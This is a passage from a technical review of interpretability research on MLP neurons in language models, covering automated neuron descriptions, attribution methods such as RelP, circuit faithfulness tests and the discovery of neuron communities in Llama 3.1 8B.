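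A random token is too easy a baseline to beat, because common words make up so much of any text that a neuron that always favoured "the" would also do far better. It would have been fairer to compare each neuron's top token with the continuation of another neuron's text. The better evidence comes from the 100 neurons whose output directions most strongly favoured one token. For 46 of them, that token followed at least one of the top 50 prefixes. One neuron favoured "part", which followed 92% of its prefixes, as in "owing in large part".

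Even an accurate description of one neuron rarely explains what the layer predicts. On 4,000 new prefixes, 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active. In every layer, the top token of the whole MLP output differed from every neuron's top token in at least about 68% of cases. When it matched a neuron's top token, that token was often a common word such as "the" or "of". When adding the MLP output changed the residual stream's top token, the new top token was usually a compromise that had ranked first in neither the stream nor the MLP output.

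### The two input directions of a gated neuron

A gated neuron's activation depends on the residual stream's dot products with two directions, the gate direction $g_i$ and a second input direction $w_i$, which many papers call "up". *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that strong activations of each sign nevertheless come from a single direction.

For a large positive gate input, Swish and GELU return nearly the same number they receive. The activation is then close to a plain product, which one can rewrite as a difference of two squares:

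$$a_i \approx (g_i \cdot x)(w_i \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[ \big((w_i + g_i)\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((w_i - g_i)\cdot x\big)^2 \right]$$

A strongly positive activation therefore needs a large component along $w_i + g_i$ (up plus gate) and a small one along $w_i - g_i$ (up minus gate). A strongly negative activation needs the reverse, and because the gate input has to be positive, the stream must then point towards $g_i - w_i$.

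Shabalin and Piotrowski get the same directions from the gradient, which gives the change in the stream that raises the activation fastest:

$$\nabla_x a_i \approx (w_i \cdot x)\, g_i + (g_i \cdot x)\, w_i$$

If the two inputs are similar in size, this points along $w_i + g_i$ when $w_i \cdot x$ is positive and along $w_i - g_i$ when it is negative.

A Swish neuron with gate direction (1, 0) and second input direction (0, 1) has an activation of 8.6 on the stream (3, 3) and −8.6 on (3, −3). The stream (3, 0) points exactly along the gate direction, but the activation is zero because the second input is zero. On (−3, −3), both inputs are negative, the gate is almost closed, and the activation is only 0.4.

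In Gemma 3 4B, most strong activations had a positive gate input. The two signs were about equally common in the neuron plotted in detail. The average direction across 300 neurons roughly matched the prediction. The approximation gets worse when one input is much larger than the other, or when the gate input is negative.

The dot product of $w_i + g_i$ and $w_i - g_i$ is $|w_i|^2 - |g_i|^2$, so the two directions are at right angles if the original vectors have the same length. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the directions are nearly at right angles. The texts at the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range can therefore be unrelated, and the neuron adds its output direction for one group and subtracts it for the other. Sorting texts by the absolute value of the activation would mix the two groups, and keeping only the positive end would leave out half of what the neuron does.

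A neuron's positive and negative activations can also have related triggers. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose most negative activations come from texts about places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. Its most positive activations come from phrases such as "the Eastern Sierra" and "the east coast".

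### Whether a neuron strengthens or removes what it detects

Gerstner and Schütze use only the weights to determine whether a neuron strengthens or weakens the direction it detects. They compute the cosine similarity between the neuron's output direction and each of its two input directions, and count a similarity as clearly nonzero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5. The table shows three possible output directions for the example neuron and ignores normalisation.

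| Output direction | (3, 3) becomes | (3, −3) becomes | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1), along $w_i$ | (3, 3.9) | (3, −3.9) | Conditional enrichment |
| (0, −0.1), against $w_i$ | (3, 2.1) | (3, −2.1) | Conditional depletion |
| (0.1, 0), along $g_i$ | (3.9, 3) | (2.1, −3) | Proportional change |

A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the second coordinate, whether that coordinate is positive or negative, and a conditional depletion neuron weakens it. Both are called conditional because they act only when the gate direction is present in the stream. A proportional change neuron strengthens the gate direction when the neuron's activation is positive and weakens it when the activation is negative. If all three weight vectors lie along one line, Gerstner and Schütze call the neuron's function simply enrichment or depletion. If the output direction is at right angles to both input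 directions, the neuron writes a different direction from the ones it detects.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the output direction resembled an input direction for 25% of all neurons and up to 50% of those in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. The similarity between their input and output directions was mostly well below 1, so they add something related to what they detect rather than an exact copy. A neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could have such weights. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons carry out the subject enrichment described earlier, but have not yet tested this by ablation. The pattern seems specific to gated models, since earlier work on GPT-2 found depletion mostly in the early layers.

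Gerstner and Schütze's case studies in OLMo 7B examine both neurons' weights and the texts that trigger them. One conditional enrichment neuron promotes "well" when both of its input directions detect "well" in the residual stream. Its strongest activation was on "Oh" in a text that continued with "well". The two input directions are almost at right angles, yet both resemble the direction for "well", just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both at 45 degrees to (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. The neuron detects the concept more precisely because requiring both inputs to be positive limits it to a quarter of the plane, whereas a single input direction would allow half.

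A depletion neuron in the last layer shows why a neuron's weights aren't enough to determine what it does. Its weights suggest that it removes "again" from the prediction. Its strong positive activations often occur on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", where it may be suppressing the similar word "again". But after "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate input is slightly negative. Swish then returns a small negative number, which reverses the sign of the activation, so the neuron strengthens "again".

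### Automated descriptions

A person can study a few hundred neurons in this way, but not all the neurons of a large model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 do the work for all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. The procedure has three steps:

1. Propose: a language model reads a few texts that strongly activate the neuron, together with the activations, and writes a short description. GPT-4 received five excerpts of 64 tokens, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).
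2. Simulate: a language model sees only the description and some other texts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Score: the score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect prediction gets 1, and a useless one gets about 0.

In its summary of the work, OpenAI says that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The average score was 0.151, according to Choi and colleagues. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but called most of these neurons "not very interesting". The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that later studies have widely adopted and extended the method.

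Choi and colleagues improved each step and described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. They collected trigger texts from both chats and web pages, because the model is a chat model trained on web text. They marked the most activating tokens with brackets instead of listing a number for every token, which produced better descriptions. A version of GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on successful descriptions, then proposed 25 candidates per sign. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter simulator scored each candidate on 20 strongly activating texts and five random ones, and they kept the candidate with the highest score. Including random texts lowers the scores of descriptions that are too broad. The process cost about $0.046 per neuron.

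Choosing among many candidate descriptions matters because their scores can vary widely. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The worst was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", while the best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

For 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert could revise a description after seeing its score, but made only about three attempts per neuron, while the model made 25. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions like the automated ones. With a simulator that had no such training, the automated descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's scored 0.34. Automated descriptions can therefore match a person's on this measure, but the measure is lenient. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for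 about 37% of the variance in activation, and most of the texts came from the top of the neuron's range.

### Describing the output as well

These descriptions cover only what activates the neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) instead gave the describing model evidence about the neuron's effect on the output. In one version, they projected the neuron's output direction onto the vocabulary and used the top and bottom tokens. In the other, they forced the neuron to a high activation on 32 random prompts and used the tokens whose logits changed most, which also captures the neuron's effects through later layers.

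They judged each description with two tests. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the model containing the neuron continued prompts such as "I think" with that neuron forced on, and then with each of two random neurons forced on instead. The description passed if a language model could use it to pick the neuron's text from the three sets, which guessing would achieve a third of the time.

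On the input test for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons, where guessing would pass about 50% of the time, descriptions based on trigger texts passed 85.6% of the time and those of Choi and colleagues 89.8%. Descriptions based on the vocabulary projection passed 71.2% of the time and those based on changed logits 74%. On the output test, the order was reversed across the models and units studied, often by a wide margin. Giving the describing model all the evidence at once worked best overall, although the descriptions of Choi and colleagues remained slightly ahead on the input test.

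Looking at both what activates a unit and what it promotes can also reveal a function that neither shows alone. One unit in their study activated on competitive business and financial texts and promoted the concept of war, so it seems to contribute to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

*ADAG* (2026), a method for labelling groups of neurons, keeps the two descriptions separate and applies simulation to the output too. Given the output description, a language model predicts, on a scale from −10 to 10, how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses each of several continuations of a prompt.

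### Giving one neuron several descriptions

A single description of a polysemantic neuron has to omit some triggers or become too vague to predict any of them. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, group them by meaning into five clusters and have a language model describe each cluster. They find that a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, responds to quantities and time periods as well as to indefinite articles.

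One way to score a description is to have a language model write ten texts that fit it, then compare the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score (AUC) is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a random one does, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
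| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Bills and colleagues | 0.64 | – |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, all evidence | – | 0.55 |

PRISM's high best-of-five scores may partly reflect taking the maximum of five scores, which tends to be higher than a single score even if the descriptions are no better. Its average scores show no clear advantage over the older methods, and in Llama they are barely above chance. PRISM always makes five clusters, so some may contain no real pattern. It is mainly useful for finding a good description among the five, which a researcher can then test on new texts.

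*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions per neuron vary. A language model writes a broad description, splits it into separate conditions and groups those that mean the same. It then rewrites each description over about five rounds, guided by how well earlier versions predicted the activations. The method found 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.464 to 0.516 in layer 20 of the Llama model. This gain is over the method's own first drafts, so it shows that feedback helps but not that the method outperforms others.

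### Why the top examples mislead

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly are a small and unusual sample of all the texts that activate it. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how distinctive each neuron's activating texts are. Neurons scored about as well as learned features when only the highest activations were used, but noticeably lower when texts came from across the whole range. Choi and colleagues observed that some behaviours depend on activations below the top range, which their descriptions may not cover. The remedy is to sample texts at several activation levels, separately for positive and negative activations, and to state the range each description covers.

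Different datasets can also lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same unit, according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues. This could happen with the "press" neuron. Many of its top prefixes came from articles about video games, so a reader might think the neuron is about game controls. Newspaper articles might have made it look like a neuron about journalists. Repeating the search on a different kind of text would expose such a mistake.

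Scores can also depend on which examples are sampled. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored sparse autoencoder features in two models using different random draws of activating texts. Almost none of the variation in simulation scores reflected lasting differences between features, and the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the descriptions had little effect on these scores. Average scores were fairly steady across draws, which hid the changes in individual features' scores.

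Choi and colleagues, in contrast, found highly correlated scores when they tested the same descriptions of 100 neurons on two separate sets of text. They used the most activating texts from each set, which may make scores more stable but also less representative. The instability result comes from learned features, so the amount of instability may differ for neurons. Anyone selecting individual neurons by score should still repeat the scoring with several samples and check that the same neurons rank highest.

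#### High scores with wrong descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the GPT-2 XL descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large collection of text for anything that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered it.

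Only 64% of the words that fit a description activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the inputs that activated it. For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" but activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, the original score did not help identify the better descriptions (its correlation with accuracy was −0.1).

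The scoring method explains how this can happen. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each description on five top texts and five random ones. The top texts all contain "2000", so the description predicts them correctly. If one text in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.05%, so this method almost always misses the error. Texts written to fit the description would include "2001" and reveal the error, which is why Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Kopf and colleagues use them. Near misses, such as "1999", are just as useful.

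#### Failing the causal test

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. If a neuron represents years, its activation should affect how the model completes "The year after 2023 is", where the correct answer is "2024". They replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt containing a different year and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found little or no causal effect across such tasks, even for neurons whose descriptions had high scores.

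The descriptions may still be right about the triggers despite this result. A neuron can respond reliably to years but contribute little to the answer, or other neurons can supply the same information when its activation changes. The second possibility is plausible given another of their experiments, in which a linear classifier predicted whether a text fitted a description. It reached an F1 score of 0.73 when it read 16 neurons with similar descriptions, and 0.69 when it read 16 random neurons from one layer. Information about a concept is therefore available from many neurons, including ones whose descriptions don't mention it, so a causal test needs to change several neurons at once.

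## Selecting the neurons that matter and testing them as a group

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and patching each one separately to find those that matter would take one run per neuron for every pair of prompts. Researchers instead use gradients to estimate every neuron's effect at once, keep the neurons with the largest estimates, and test them as a group by intervening on them in the model.

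### Attribution

An attribution starts from a metric $m$, such as a logit difference. The gradient of $m$ with respect to a neuron's activation measures how fast the metric changes as the activation rises, including any change that comes through later layers. Multiplying the gradient by the difference in activation between two prompts estimates what patching the neuron would do:

$$\text{attr}_i = \left(a_i^{\text{clean}} - a_i^{\text{corr}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

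This method, attribution patching, takes two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get all the gradients. When there is no second prompt, researchers usually set the corrupted activation to zero, so the estimate becomes the activation times the gradient.

In the toy model, let $m$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "the". Neuron 1 has an activation of 3 in the clean context and 0 in the corrupted one. Each unit of its activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "Paris" and subtracts 0.5 from the logit of "the", so its gradient is 1 and its attribution is 3. Neuron 2 has an activation of 1 in the clean context and 3 in the corrupted one, but it raises both logits equally, so its gradient and attribution are 0. The attributions sum to 3, which matches the earlier drop from resampling the whole layer. Ranking neurons by their activation in the corrupted context would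 have picked neuron 2, which has no effect on $m$.

The estimate is exact here only because everything after the neurons is linear. In a real model, normalisation, attention and further MLP layers follow the neurons, and these are nonlinear. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but patching can change a neuron's activation by a large amount.

#### Integrated gradients

One remedy is to measure the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean activation and take the average:

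$$\text{attr}_i = \left(a_i^{\text{clean}} - a_i^{\text{corr}}\right)\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\right|_{a_i^{\text{corr}} + \frac{k}{n}\left(a_i^{\text{clean}} - a_i^{\text{corr}}\right)}$$

If only this neuron's activation changes and the steps are small enough, the result equals the true effect of patching it. However, ten steps need ten backward passes, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that neurons can share those passes only if none of them depends on another. The amount of computation therefore grows with both the depth of the model and the number of steps.

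#### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but changes how the gradient passes through the nonlinear steps. It holds three quantities fixed at their values in the run: the divisor in each normalisation, the attention weights, and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in Swish, so that Swish becomes $z$ times a constant.

RelP halves the gradient at the product inside a gated neuron, because a score would otherwise double at every gated layer it passed through. For example, if the frozen gate gives 2 and the other input is 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 2 × 3 for the gate and 3 × 2 for the other input, a total of 12, which is twice the activation.

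The table compares the estimates with the real effect of deleting each neuron from the toy model in the clean context. The model now ends with an RMS normalisation, and the metric is again "Paris" minus "the".

| Neuron | Activation × gradient | RelP | Actual drop in the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| 2 | −0.18 | 0 | −0.22 |

The plain gradient underestimates neuron 1's effect by about a fifth, while RelP's estimate is within 3%. But RelP misses neuron 2's small effect entirely, because that neuron affects the metric only through the divisor that RelP freezes. In a full model, RelP would also miss the effect of a neuron that works by changing where later heads attend.

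Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked both methods against activation patching in eight models. In each prompt, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for plain attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. These scores are for whole MLP outputs, so they don't measure how well RelP ranks individual neurons.

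### Faithfulness and completeness

A set of neurons with high attributions, which researchers call a circuit, still needs a test by intervention. Marks and colleagues use two scores. Let $m(M)$ be the average metric for the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the average with every neuron ablated, $m(C)$ the average with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(M \setminus C)$ the average with only the circuit ablated:

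$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If the metric is 4 for the intact model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 1 for the rest of the model alone, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.25. The two scores don't have to add up to 1. Suppose a model has two copies of a mechanism, each sufficient, and the circuit contains one of them. Both scores are then 1, and only the completeness score shows that the circuit is missing the other copy.

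Both scores depend on the ablation. Mean ablation over sentences of one kind preserves whatever those sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to account for what differs between them. Faithfulness is also a ratio of averages, so a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can still score 1.

### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues applied these scores to sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to prefer "have" to "has". In Pythia-70M, a very small model, it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour, while fewer than 100 learned features explained most of it. This is weaker evidence against neurons than it looked, because Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of a model's vectors, including the coordinates of the MLP output, which are arbitrary by the rotation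 argument.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with real MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence types, including simple ones ("The parents") and ones with a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"). For each type, they computed attributions on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether a noun is singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 other pairs, mean-ablating everything else.

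With integrated gradients, circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP output coordinates. RelP made the neuron circuits even smaller, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neuron circuits were also about 100 times smaller in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and substantially smaller in the 9-billion-parameter one. In Llama, neurons still did better than output coordinates when Arora and colleagues computed attributions without the second sentence of each pair, and when they set ablated units to zero.

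The count of 200 treats a neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. It also applies to a narrow task, choosing between two verb forms in sentences built from templates. The connections among the neurons are much more numerous. When Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and pruned connections rather than neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

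In a larger circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, the neurons at the subject and the preposition after it are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. One of them, in layer 17, activates on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the last few layers and respond to pronouns and verb forms. The automated descriptions of these neurons are often poor. The description of the layer 17 neuron's positive activations begins "words indicating qualities or categories", and Arora and colleagues had to read the texts themselves to recognise that it responds to plurals.

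RelP's advantage depends on the kind of component it scores. Arora and colleagues also ran it on a benchmark that builds circuits in Llama 3.1 from whole attention heads and MLP layers. Averaged over tasks and circuit sizes, the faithfulness of RelP's circuits differed from the ideal value of 1 by 0.08, and the best plain-gradient method did equally well.

### From Dallas to Austin

The agreement task only requires a choice between two words. For a second task, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions that each take two steps to answer. For example, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Their metric was the sum of the five highest logits, and they kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of it. This metric is flawed because a neuron that raises all logits equally increases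 the sum without changing the prediction.

For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. These match the groups that an earlier study found in a different model by using learned features. Two groups respond to the words "capital" and "state", two represent Dallas and Texas, and two promote an answer, one for capitals in general and one for Austin. Some labels are loose, since one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston and one "say Austin" neuron is linked to words ending in "un".

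To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as one would expect if the group carries the intermediate step. However, they chose the neurons by hand and used a separate constant for each group, and a constant such as −4 pushes activations far outside their normal range. The results show that the groups can control the answer, but not how much each contributes in an ordinary run.

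One test, run on all 50 questions, scaled the activation of a single neuron in layer 23, the one with the highest attribution among those that promote capitals. Scaling it between zero and twice its normal value was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. Like Merullo and colleagues' capital vector, the neuron always adds the same direction, so its direct effect is probably to raise capitals relative to states, not to select the right capital.

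### Searching for neurons that recur together

In both of these cases the researchers knew what they were looking for. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that matter together on many prompts, and worked out afterwards what each group does. They ran 10 million prompts through three steps:

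1. Attribution. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every neuron by the size of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Co-occurrence graph. They linked two neurons if both made the top five on the same prompts far more often than chance would predict. For example, two neurons that each appear on 1% of 10 million prompts should share about 1,000 by chance, give or take about 32. If they share 2,000, the link gets a weight of about 32 standard deviations. The minimum was eight.
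3. Clustering. The Leiden algorithm divided the graph into groups with strong links inside them, which Shilov and colleagues call communities. A resolution setting determines how strong the links must be, and they pooled the results of six settings. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

The choice of score mattered. In a smaller run, at least one community passed the tests below on 9.94% of prompts with activation times gradient, 6.31% with the gradient alone, and 2.72% with activation alone. Shuffling neurons between communities within each layer gave 2.91%, so choosing by activation alone was no better than random regrouping.

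#### Three causal tests

Each community then faced three tests on 10 million new prompts. All of them set neurons to zero at the last token, within some or all of the layers that the community spans, and measure how far the prediction moves:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $p$ is the intact prediction and $q$ is the prediction after the intervention.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL needed to pass |
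|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | at least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-active neurons | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-active neurons | at most 0.2 |

The always-active neurons are 17 neurons that made the top five on more than 20% of prompts. If the model was certain of a token, a KL of 0.7 (with natural logarithms) means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82%. The layer test is needed because any group of neurons would count as sufficient in a layer that doesn't affect the prediction.

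The search found thousands of communities, of which these are a few:

| Function | Neurons | Prompt | Top prediction before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | are → is |
| Copy a name from the context | 7 | "malware camouflages as Delta.exe … should check the" | Delta → location |
| Multiply and divide | 42 | "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x" | 47 → 43 |
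| Promote "each other" | 6 | "farmers often come together to help" | each → their |

A language model classified the communities found at one resolution setting, labeling 42.3% of them as common phrases and 2.9% as grammar. The grammar communities still accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained, because grammatical choices recur in all kinds of text. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

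### Six neurons that act after "an"

One community of neurons passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". In English, the word after "an" must begin with a vowel sound. To find out how often the article depends on these neurons, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 other prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. They focused on six of the community's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

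| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL | Mean change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-active neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and those four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token originally had an average probability of 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is large. For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicted "essential" with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, its top prediction was "crucial", which would follow "a" rather than "an". Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. For a small group of prompts, including fixed expressions such as "to give you an example", the predictions didn't depend on the community.

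The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and keeping only ten of those neurons preserved most predictions almost completely. Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing them along with nearly all the others in their layers. Some of the remaining neurons must therefore, on balance, push the prediction further from the original once the six are gone.

These results partly establish the neurons' function. The article "an" triggers them, and they shift the model's predictions towards words that can follow it. Shilov and colleagues don't report what the neurons write to the residual stream. They suggest that some communities may reinforce one or two shared directions across layers and that others may carry out successive steps. The figures for "an" are consistent with either explanation.

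#### Redundancy among the six

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six neurons on 100 prompts that the community explains. They held the other neurons in the six layers at zero, except for the always-active ones.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
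| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron is the strongest, since it recovers most of the prediction on its own. Yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing, because the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can mostly make up for its absence by themselves. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. An experimenter who removed one neuron at a time here would have concluded that none of the six matters.

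Neurons are not always redundant. In the community that copies names from the context, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. But for facts, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model answer wrongly, and that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. A null result from one neuron is therefore weak evidence, as with the year neurons that Huang and colleagues tested.

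### How much of the model's behaviour this covers

Of the held-out prompts, 10.3% had at least one layer whose contribution a single community could explain, meaning that the community passed all three tests there. The share was 8.7% for at least four such layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. When communities were limited to 16 neurons, the share with at least one such layer was 6.7%.

On a prompt that counts towards the 10.3%, the community only has to replace the rest of its own layer at the last token. All the attention layers, all the MLP neurons at earlier positions and possibly every other MLP layer are working normally, so the figure doesn't mean that these neurons explain a tenth of the model's predictions. For a prompt in the 3.3%, the community replaces the rest of the layer in twelve of the model's 32 layers at once, which is a much stronger result.

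The search also gives each prompt many chances to count, because there are thousands of communities, and one that spans six layers can pass in any of 21 unbroken stretches of its layer list. The result for shuffled communities, about 3%, shows how often a prompt can count without meaningful groups. In a single layer, one strong neuron may be enough to pass, whichever neurons it is grouped with. Shilov and colleagues give no shuffled figure for four or twelve layers, where a group should pass by chance much less often.

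The true figure could also be higher than 10.3%. The method can miss a mechanism because the data contain too few examples of it, because the gradient gives a poor estimate of its neurons' importance, or because the clustering splits them up. At each resolution setting, a neuron can belong to only one community, although it may take part in several mechanisms. The method also examines only the last token, so it can't find a group that reads a number at one position and adds it at another.

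#### Zero ablation and the always-active neurons

Zero ablation also removes constant contributions that later layers rely on, so it tends to make the necessity tests easier to pass and the sufficiency test harder. The "an" predictions persisted after some 86,000 neurons were zeroed, which is therefore good evidence of sufficiency. The necessity figure of 4.99 is less reliable. The six random neurons are a weak control, because many neurons are barely active on a given prompt and zeroing them changes little. A better test would replace the activations of the six selected neurons with their values from prompts ending in "a", which would also show directly whether the neurons encode the difference between the two articles.

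The always-active neurons are needed because of zero ablation. Arora and colleagues had removed 12 such neurons by hand from their circuits in the Instruct version of the model, because they appeared on every task and at many positions. Three of the four retained in the "an" experiment are on that list. Retaining the four doesn't inflate the community's measured effect, because they also stay on in the layer test. The drop in median KL from 3.15 to 0.053 comes from the six neurons alone. But the six have been shown to be sufficient only when the other four are also retained.

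#### The excluded final layers

Shilov and colleagues excluded the last two layers from the search because attributions there were spread over more neurons, even on individual prompts. The coverage figures therefore leave out the layers where small groups are hardest to find. Oskin found in smaller models that the last layers can have a large direct effect on the output, and several of the highest-scoring neurons in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit are in the last two layers of Llama.

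Models look less sparse when all layers are measured at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse units that people can describe concisely. They tested a mixture-of-experts Qwen model and found that keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Both studies chose neurons by activation, which did badly in Shilov and colleagues' comparison, so a better method might need fewer. Even so, the gap between a fifth of all neurons and the six behind "an" suggests that groups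 as small as six are the exception.

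## Choosing between neurons and learned features

Six neurons can account for much of what Llama predicts after "an", but most MLP outputs involve thousands of neurons, many of them polysemantic. From 2023, many researchers therefore trained separate networks to find better units, called features. If superposition is common, a larger dictionary of features could give each concept its own unit. Learned features were also rated easier to describe than neurons in automated tests. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 found a smaller advantage, and in late layers many of the most active learned features are copies of neurons.

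### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector, here the MLP output $y$, and rebuilds it from a few active features:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

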